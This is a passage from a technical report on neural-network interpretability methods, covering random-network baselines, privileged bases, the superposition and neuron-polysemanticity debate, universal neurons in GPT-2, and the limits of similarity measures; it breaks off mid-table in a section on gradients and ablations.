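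A small number of inputs with extreme values can distort Pearson's coefficient. Suppose two units are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, on 99 per cent of tokens. On the other 1 per cent, the first token of each text, both take the value 30. Their correlation over the whole dataset is 0.90. Leaving out the first tokens reduces it to 0. A rank correlation, which ignores how extreme the values are, would be only about 0.03 even with those tokens included. Both checks take little computation, and a large drop in either suggests that a few unusual positions produced the result.

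### What untrained networks show

Correlations that come only from the design and the inputs should also appear in a network that has learned nothing. For linear units with random weights, the formula for corr(A, B) from earlier gives a rough idea of their size. A typical correlation is about 1/√D, where D is the effective number of independent directions in the layer's inputs:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the inputs along one principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. If the inputs vary equally in 768 directions, the correlation between two random units is typically about ±0.04. If most of the variation lies in a few directions and D is 10, it is typically about ±0.3. Whether a coefficient of 0.3 is remarkable therefore depends on how the layer's inputs vary.

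Sparse autoencoders can also find apparently meaningful features in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model with its starting weights, before any training
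- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred

They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they examined and sampled 100 features from each one. Another language model described each feature from examples of what activated it, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained model, while the control scored near chance. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations showed a similar pattern. The trained model stood out more among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed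 as models grew.

The control suggests why random models do so well. An ordinary random model gives a token the same input vector each time, and its random weights scramble that vector in a consistent way. An autoencoder can therefore still find a feature that detects a single token, and such a feature is easy to describe. In the control, tokens have no consistent vectors, so the autoencoder has little to detect.

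Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low, with many features responding to just one token or a few. The usual scores did not capture this difference. The result may also be partly specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

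*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analysis, they found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the scenes, because they ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests.

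In a similar experiment, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from the film website IMDb through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Repeated testing could explain some of the correlations. With 300 sentences, a coefficient of 0.11 passes the threshold, and about 38 of 768 unrelated units would pass by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the probe's accuracy, since Méloux and colleagues measured it by cross-validation, on sentences the probe had not trained on. The probe probably works because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" enter BERT as different vectors, and the random weights preserve some of the difference. The activations do contain information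 about sentiment, but a random BERT has not learned to use it.

### What does beating an untrained network establish?

One remedy is to repeat the analysis on randomised copies of the network and accept a finding only if the trained network scores higher than nearly all of them. Méloux and colleagues turned this into a formal test. Applied to probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. Unit 5 in a random copy does not correspond to unit 5 in the trained network, so a researcher studying correlations between units has to compare the trained pair's correlation with all the correlations in the random copies, or at least with those in the same layer.

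If a trained pair correlates at 0.8 and pairs in the random copies rarely exceed 0.3, the architecture and inputs alone don't explain the correlation, so training must have contributed. But it may have done so by teaching both units to respond to the same feature, as with A and D, which feed different outputs in the small network. Similarly, in the networks of Lange and colleagues, training made the upstream measures more consistent, but they remained poor predictors of the downstream ones.

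Méloux and colleagues call correcting these errors "a very low bar". In their view, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same recordings, and comparison with a random network rules out only the explanation that nothing was learned.

A unit that fails the test could still be useful. A trained model may depend on a word detector that random weights would also have provided. Failure removes only one reason for thinking that training created the unit.

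The comparison also depends on the choice of random network. Heap and colleagues found that trained models were more similar to models with random weights matched to the trained ones than to models with their original starting weights. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. If so, researchers who compare a trained model only with its starting weights could mistake a change of scale for a more interesting effect of training.

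### Why the activation function matters

So far, this report has treated each unit as a meaningful part of the network whose correlations might need explaining. Whether this is justified depends largely on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its activation.

Suppose that a layer computes two independent quantities, s and t, each in its own unit. Another network might store them in mixed form:

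h₁ = (s + t) / √2 and h₂ = (s − t) / √2

If the layer is linear, the next layer can recover s from the sum of h₁ and h₂, and t from their difference. The two networks produce the same outputs, but their unit statistics differ. The original units are uncorrelated, while the mixed units have a correlation of (variance of s − variance of t) / (variance of s + variance of t), which is 0.5 if the variances are 3 and 1. This correlation is +1 on inputs where only s varies and −1 on inputs where only t varies. Removing either mixed unit damages both s and t.

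A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. Mixing units before a ReLU is not equivalent to mixing them afterward, so in general the next layer cannot undo the mixing. This favors computations that line up with single units, and researchers say such a layer has a "privileged basis".

In a transformer, each multilayer perceptron (MLP) block applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, then mixes the activations linearly to form its output. Arora and colleagues compared the hidden activations with the block outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, using text such as "The parents", after which the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". In each case, they looked for the smallest set of coordinates that could reproduce this behavior when all the others were fixed at their averages. The sets were about 100 times smaller for the hidden activations than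 for the outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the unit-by-unit nonlinearity gives the hidden activations a privileged basis.

Earlier comparisons had used block outputs, which made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoder features. A gap remained when Arora and colleagues chose neurons by Integrated Gradients, but it closed when they used RelP, a different gradient method, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Hidden activations are the better choice for correlations, because a correlation between two coordinates of a block's output, like one between h₁ and h₂, may depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

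### Networks whose parts are not single units

Some unit-by-unit nonlinearities favor separate units more strongly than others. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, stays close to 0 when a unit's summed input is clearly negative, so a unit can be inactive throughout one task and active in another. Tanh maps the sum to between −1 and 1, so a very negative sum makes the unit strongly active in the negative direction. For sums near 0, tanh is almost linear, so mixing tasks within a unit does little harm.

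In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested how much this matters in recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks from cognitive science. They concentrated on two tasks that share no computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger.

The researchers first measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network. They then looked for one part of each network that was necessary only for the first task and another that was necessary only for the second. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares the other, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

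They considered subspaces as well as groups of single units. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activation space, and each direction may mix many units. In the example above, the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together is a subspace that contains only s. To remove a subspace, they converted the activations to new axes, set the relevant coordinates to 0 at every time step, and converted the result back to the original axes. Their index is higher when each removal harms its own task, and lower when it also harms the other task.

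| What Saha and colleagues removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces, after rotating the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces, with axes that need not be perpendicular | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a search for a better way to divide the single units reached only 0.08. Someone analyzing units would have concluded that the network had no separate parts for the two tasks, although subspaces separated the tasks fairly well.

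The differences between the last two rows deserve little weight. Rotated axes are a special case of axes that need not be perpendicular, so the best possible score in the bottom row can't be lower than the one above it. The softplus network's score of 0.70 is lower, so the search did not find the best axes. The search was for subspaces that could each support their own task, not for the highest index. Two such unrelated tasks are also a favourable case. But Saha and colleagues measured the damage on data they had not used to choose the subspaces, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the main contrast.

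Their evidence from pretrained vision and language models is weaker. They looked for separate subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style, and for a sentence's meaning and its grammar. They evaluated the subspaces by retrieval. In the vision test, each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, and they checked which ones lay closest to it in each subspace. Successful retrieval shows that a model represents content and style in separable directions but, like a unit's selectivity, doesn't show that the model uses them separately. The recurrent networks provide stronger evidence of separate use.

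If a network stores its computations the way the tanh network does, clusters of correlated units do not reliably identify its parts. Two units can each contribute to both tasks and correlate positively during one and negatively during the other, as h₁ and h₂ do.

### Are neurons a good unit of analysis?

Mixing is also central to a long-running argument about language models. A neuron is "polysemantic" if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as representing more features than there are neurons, in nearly perpendicular directions. This works if the features are rare enough to seldom occur together. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. One of its examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier,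 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition makes correlations between units hard to interpret. Suppose three independent features share two units, with weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on the first unit and 0, 0.87 and −0.87 on the second. If the features have equal variances, the units are uncorrelated, although both respond to the second and third features. If the third feature's variance becomes four times as large, the correlation rises to 0.45. Both figures combine a negative contribution from the second feature with a positive one from the third, so neither describes a single relationship between the units.

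However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons. The mixture of s and t is an example, since it has no more features than units.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He now thinks that the neuron known for responding to both cats and cars detects a V shape that appears in pictures of both. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata also reports that no later unit reads the combination of dog neurons that seemed, in another famous example,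 to hide a car feature.

Much of his explanation concerns architecture. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After he added later design improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In an earlier experiment with language models, described in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a different activation function raised from 35 to 60 per cent the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis, though it may have done so by hiding other features. Whether a unit's statistics look meaningful can therefore depend on the network's design.

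For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which he treats as a single meaning that branched out.

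IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the 90 per cent are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large increase, although a change in the standard could account for some of it.

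The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies more on interventions. It studied a newer Qwen model that activates only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these experts increased the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all their effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

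Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a Pearson correlation may reflect a good deal of activity that hardly affects the output. If a neuron's activations followed a normal distribution, about two-thirds of their variance would come from the 94 per cent in between. Real activations often have more extreme values, which would lower that share. A neuron's strong and weak activations can also correspond to different concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were polysemantic, but that different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation.

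It is not yet clear how general these results are. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of that number. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the findings also need testing on unusual material, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. The changing meanings of BERT's neurons are a good reason to take this argument seriously.

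Another way to approach the dispute is to ask what a neuron adds to the model as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that later layers read. Its inputs may be varied while its contribution stays simple. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron has one clear function, although its inputs make it look polysemantic and an automated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

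Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. The result is also compatible with the finding that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, because it concerns a neuron's output rather than its inputs.

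If this picture is right, a correlation between two neurons is easier to interpret than superposition would suggest, because it usually connects two things a researcher can describe. But it doesn't measure the vectors the neurons add. Two neurons that both add "John", one in text about software and one in scripture, might never be active on the same text, while two that are always active together might add unrelated words.

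Pairs of neurons may also be too small a group to study. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to that fact. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries more broadly that a neuron with an innocent description could do something quite different in combination with others. Such neurons need not be correlated, just as the units U and V, whose product formed an output, were not.

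## Does a neuron that recurs in another network do the same job there?

Researchers also correlate neurons across separately trained networks. A neuron whose responses recur across different random starting weights is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, so it is a promising candidate for a real part of a mechanism. But researchers usually match neurons across networks by their responses, and a neuron's job also includes its effect on the output, which may differ between networks.

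### Finding a neuron's counterpart

The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers have to search for a unit's counterpart in another network. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design from different random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The researchers ran the networks on the same photographs and calculated Pearson's coefficient between every unit in a layer of one network and every unit in the same layer of another.

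Li and colleagues then paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in the first network its most highly correlated unit in the second, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and maximizes the total correlation. The two methods mostly agreed for units with close counterparts. For other units, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated than the semi-matching partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and the other only five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner in one-to-one matching.

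Even semi-matching left many units without a counterpart that correlated above 0.5. These units made up 17 per cent of the first convolutional layer, 37 of the second, 63 of the third, 92 of the fourth and 75 of the fifth.

A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has spread over several units. To check this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each target almost as well as the whole layer. From the third layer onwards, the predictions were poor regardless of the number of units used. At least in early layers, two networks can share small subspaces but divide them among their units differently.

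### How good is the best match by chance?

Choosing the best match from many candidate units produces a positive correlation even if none of them is related to the neuron. Over 1,000 independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The largest fully connected layers in the networks of Li and colleagues have 4,096 units. The highest of 4,096 independent values is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, so the best match would correlate at about 0.11, or 0.12 if strong negative correlations also count as matches.

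This selection effect shrinks as the number of inputs grows and is negligible with millions of independent inputs, but the effect of giving both networks the same inputs remains. Suppose that both layers consist of linear units with random weights, and that their inputs vary equally in 10 directions. Two units from different networks then typically correlate at about ±0.3, as two units in the same network would, and the best of 4,096 candidates reaches nearly 0.9 however many inputs the researcher uses. With 768 such directions, the best match still reaches about 0.13.

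In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) paired the units of image classifiers one to one and averaged the correlations over all layers. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. A good match between trained networks is therefore weak evidence that both learned the same thing, unless it exceeds the match between untrained ones.

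Comparisons of whole layers have the same selection problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that if the models are unrelated, this selection inflates the score by an amount at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs. That limit is about a quarter higher for two 48-layer models than for two 12-layer ones.

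Their remedy is to shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, so that its activations on one photograph line up with the other model's activations on a different one. They then repeat the whole search, including the choice of the highest score. Many shuffles give a threshold, c, that chance rarely exceeds, and the corrected score is:

corrected score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if this is negative

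Earlier work reported that the overall geometry of models' activations becomes more alike as the models grow. After the correction, that trend largely disappeared, although models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and applies each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once.

A researcher could correct neuron matching in the same way, but shuffling breaks the link between the two networks' inputs, so it removes the effect of shared inputs as well as any shared learning. Two neurons may therefore match better than they do in the shuffled data only because both networks received the same photographs.

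### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a baseline that keeps the shared input. They ran five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights, on 100 million tokens of varied text. For each neuron in one version, they found the most highly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four of the same size.

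For the baseline, they multiplied the activations in each layer of the other models by a matrix of random numbers. This approximately rotates the layer, so each new coordinate is a random mixture of all its neurons. They then searched these coordinates for the best match too. A neuron's "excess correlation" is:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any rotated coordinate)

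The rotated layers process the same text and have the same number of candidates, so the subtraction accounts for both shared inputs and selection. A high excess means that the match depends on single neurons and would not appear in arbitrary directions. It is less useful for ruling out a shared input feature. A random mixture of thousands of neurons rarely correlates closely with any one of them, so two neurons that detect the same word should match far better than the baseline, even if their effects on later layers differ.

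Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. These shares are low even though the models being compared had the same design and training data, which should favour finding matches.

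Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular word, the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much each neuron directly raises or lowers the score of every token by multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers had a recognisable pattern of effects. "Prediction" neurons raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050, while "suppression" neurons lower them. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered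 them at the very end.

The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the group they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years therefore tends to be active just before a year, and a researcher who looked only at its activity could easily conclude that it predicts years. The same network also has neurons that raise the scores of years, so neurons with similar responses may have opposite effects.

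Gurnee and colleagues intervened on an entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, one of those that work through the final normalisation step. They fixed it at a range of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values made the model less certain but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. GPT-2 small contained a similar neuron and another with the opposite effect.

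In another experiment, they removed a fourth-layer neuron's contribution to the input of one attention head in the next layer, a component that moves information between tokens. When the neuron's activation was positive, removing its contribution made the head attend less to the first token and produce a larger output. Since the first token carries no information about the text, the neuron seems to help switch the head off.

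These experiments are good evidence of what particular neurons do, but the researchers chose those neurons for their weights and tested them within one model. The weight patterns in the five models show that the same kinds of neuron occur at similar depths. They do not show that a neuron and its best match have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues describe matched activations as a simple form of functional universality, reasoning that the two neurons are the end points of subnetworks that compute the same output. That is reasonable for the computation leading up to each neuron, but it leaves out everything the network does afterwards.

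There is also evidence that neurons can respond alike without having matching weights. GPT-2 medium has many universal neurons that look like duplicates, including 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text. But when Gurnee and colleagues compared weights instead of activations, they found very few true duplicates. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that such neurons respond alike to common features but differently to rarer ones. Those differences would have little effect on a correlation over 100 million tokens.

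### What happens when universal neurons are removed?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training and then removed them. They used 5 million tokens and copies of five GPT-2 small models saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. They kept the threshold of 0.5 but compared the reference model with one other model at a time, so a neuron counted as universal if it had a counterpart above the threshold in just one other model.

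| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had appeared by the first saved copy, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal in the next copy, and more than 90 per cent in the last two layers. The trend is the same at each threshold, but the share of neurons that count as universal falls almost fivefold as the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so a claim such as "5 per cent of neurons are universal" depends heavily on the threshold.

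Nandan and colleagues tested the importance of the universal neurons by setting all their outputs to zero. They then measured the increase in loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move. As a control, they did the same to all the other neurons. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing the others had little effect. The universal neurons in the first layer mattered most. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts, without numerical values.

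If the control removed all the other neurons, as described, GPT-2 small lost about 94 per cent of its neurons with little damage. In the tests by inneratom-ai, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed more than a third of its neurons for each token to keep its loss low. The models differ, but the gap is wide enough that the GPT-2 result needs replication.

The control group also differs from the universal neurons in the size of its weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights, so removing them would do more damage whether or not other networks contained a counterpart. A fairer control would be the same number of neurons from the same layer with equally large weights. Nandan and colleagues did repeat the comparison layer by layer and got the same result, so differences in depth do not explain it.

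Even with perfect controls, this experiment could show only that universal neurons matter as a group, not that a neuron in one model and its counterpart in another push the predictions in the same direction. Because the GPT-2 models share a vocabulary, researchers could test this directly by recording how removing each neuron changes the score of every token, then checking whether matched neurons have more similar effects than other pairs from the same two layers. Neither study reports such a test.

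### The same function with different hidden units

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain mathematically why matched responses need not have matched effects, even in two networks that always give the same output. They start with a two-layer linear network. It multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies these by W₂ to get the output:

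h = W₁x and y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. The hidden activations, however, change from h to Qh.

For example, let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated with variance 1, let W₁ be the identity matrix, and let the output be x₁ + x₂. Let Q have rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436). The second hidden unit becomes 0.9x₁ + 0.436x₂, which has variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and covariance 0.9 with the first. The correlation between the two hidden units therefore rises from 0 to 0.9.

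| | Original network | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | x₁ | x₁ |
| Second hidden unit | x₂ | 0.9x₁ + 0.436x₂ |
| Correlation between them | 0 | 0.9 |
| Outgoing weight of first unit | 1 | −1.06 |
| Outgoing weight of second unit | 1 | 2.29 |
| Output | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |

The first unit has the same activation in both networks on every input, so a search for counterparts would match it with a correlation of 1. But raising its activation by 1 raises the output by 1 in the original network and lowers the output by 1.06 in the second network. The second network's other unit adds too much x₁ to the output, and the first unit cancels the excess. Semi-matching would also pair both units in the second network with the original x₁ unit, since the other unit correlates with x₁ at 0.9 and with x₂ at only 0.44.

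This freedom extends to the activations of a whole layer. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden activations form the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, a common way to compare models with brains. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

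### Does noise limit this freedom?

Trained networks often have hidden activations that reflect the structure of their task, so something must favour such solutions. Braun and colleagues call a solution task-specific if the training data alone determine how similar the hidden activations are for any two inputs. In a task-agnostic solution, these similarities also depend on the choice of weights.

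They tested three possible pressures towards task-specific solutions in linear networks. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs forces a network to adopt one, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because it depends on the two matrices separately. Random changes to W₂ do more harm if the hidden activations are large, and random changes to W₁ do more harm if W₂ is large.

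In the example, suppose every weight receives independent noise with a small variance v. The expected squared error rises from about 6v in the original network to 14.8v after the change, mainly because the outgoing weights are larger. The lowest possible value is 4v, which the network reaches only if each hidden unit computes just a multiple of x₁ + x₂, the only quantity the output depends on, and has an outgoing weight equal to the multiplier.

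If two linear networks compute the same function and both are as robust as possible to noise in the weights, units with identical activations also have identical outgoing weights. The formulas of Braun and colleagues imply this for larger linear networks too. But a unit in one network may have no counterpart in the other, because the hidden layer can still rotate. For example, one robust network could put all of x₁ + x₂ into a single unit, and another could divide it between two.

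Nonlinear networks are less free than linear ones to rotate their layers, because a ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis. When Brown and colleagues rotated the layers of a trained image classifier and retrained the layers after them, accuracy fell about as much as if the rotated layers had random weights. Reordering and rescaling units are among the changes that always preserve a ReLU network's output, and neither affects the correlation between two given units.

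But Braun and colleagues also list two ways to add units to a ReLU network without changing its output. The first adds a unit with any incoming weights and no outgoing ones. If its incoming weights match another unit's, the two correlate perfectly, yet the new unit has no effect. The second duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. The two copies' outgoing weights only need to add up to the original, so they could also be 2 and −1 times the original weight, which would give two identical units opposite effects.

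Braun and colleagues applied such changes to ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. When they added noise to the weights, the networks with rescaled, useless or duplicated units lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Noise in the inputs had no such effect. These results agree with the linear theory, but they cover only a few constructed alternatives in one small type of network. Without a complete description of the solutions available to a nonlinear network, Braun and colleagues cannot show that such a network must use a task-specific solution to be robust.

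Training may still favour robust solutions. GPT-2 was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Braun and colleagues suggest that such penalties could favour task-specific solutions. Two matched GPT-2 neurons may therefore be more likely to have similar effects than the linear example suggests, but this has to be measured.

### What could be decoded and what the network computes

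Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Braun and colleagues: representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Their argument is short. Call two layers representationally similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. Any label that depends only on the input, such as the object in a photograph, is then equally predictable from both layers. They call this functional similarity. In symbols, for layers Z₁ and Z₂ and a label Y, it requires that:

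I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Here I is conditional mutual information, so the equation means that once one layer is known, the other adds no information about Y. The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because two layers can both encode the object's identity but retain different details of the background.

Because perfect decoders rarely exist in practice, they also prove a version for limited ones, such as linear decoders. They tested it on 58 image classifiers, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured functional similarity by "stitching", which means training a small connecting layer to feed one network's activations into the later layers of another. As the layers became better at reconstructing each other, the probability that the stitched network kept at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy approached 1. The experiments covered only image classifiers, none of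 them transformers, and each comparison was between networks of the same broad type.

Almudévar and Ortega use "function" to mean what an ideal decoder could extract from a layer, whereas Braun and colleagues use it to mean the output that the network actually computes. Suppose two networks have the same hidden units, x₁ and x₂, but one outputs x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. A decoder could calculate either output from either hidden layer, so the layers are functionally similar under the first definition. They are not under the second, because raising x₂ raises one network's output and lowers the other's.

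*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity scores can also be interpreted in terms of decoding, as the average similarity between the outputs of linear decoders over many possible targets. Such scores are well suited to testing whether one network's activations would be useful for another task, but they don't show which of the decodable quantities the network uses.

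Stitching does run the later layers, but the connecting layer can do much of the computation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together models trained on different tasks and types of data, and even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that testing only in the forward direction can make networks seem functionally similar when they are not. Almudévar and Ortega likewise require stitching to succeed in both directions. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would pass even that test, because a linear layer can flip the sign of x₂ in either direction.

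*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses a stricter test. It rotates each network's activations to separate the part that affects behaviour from the rest, copies only that part from one network into the other, and checks whether the second network then behaves as expected. It learns one rotation per network, which has to work for swaps in both directions and within each network.

Grant applied this method to small networks that saw up to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Swaps between two recurrent networks worked well. Swaps between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, although their hidden activations appeared similar under CKA. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state, whereas the transformer recomputes the count at each step from the earlier symbols. Replacing the transformer's hidden activations at one step therefore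 does not change the count it uses at the next.

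## What do gradients and ablations miss?

Since recordings don't reveal what a unit does to the output, the obvious remedy is to measure its effect, either with a derivative or by removing the unit. But both measurements can be zero for a unit that matters. Suppose an output adds the activations of two units but cannot exceed 1:

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

On an input where h₁ and h₂ are both 1, y is 1. A slight change to either unit leaves y at 1, so both derivatives are zero. Removing either unit alone also leaves y at 1, because the other is enough, but removing both takes y to 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, whereas the Shapley value for each is 0.5.

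The example combines two problems, saturation and redundancy. In saturation, the output has reached a flat region where small changes have no effect. In redundancy, either unit can produce the output without the other. A third problem, cancellation, arises when a unit influences the output along two paths with opposite effects. The table lists the three separately.

| Problem | Output | h₁ and h₂ | Derivative for h₁ | Fall in y without h₁ | Fall in y without both |
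|---|---|---|---|---|---|
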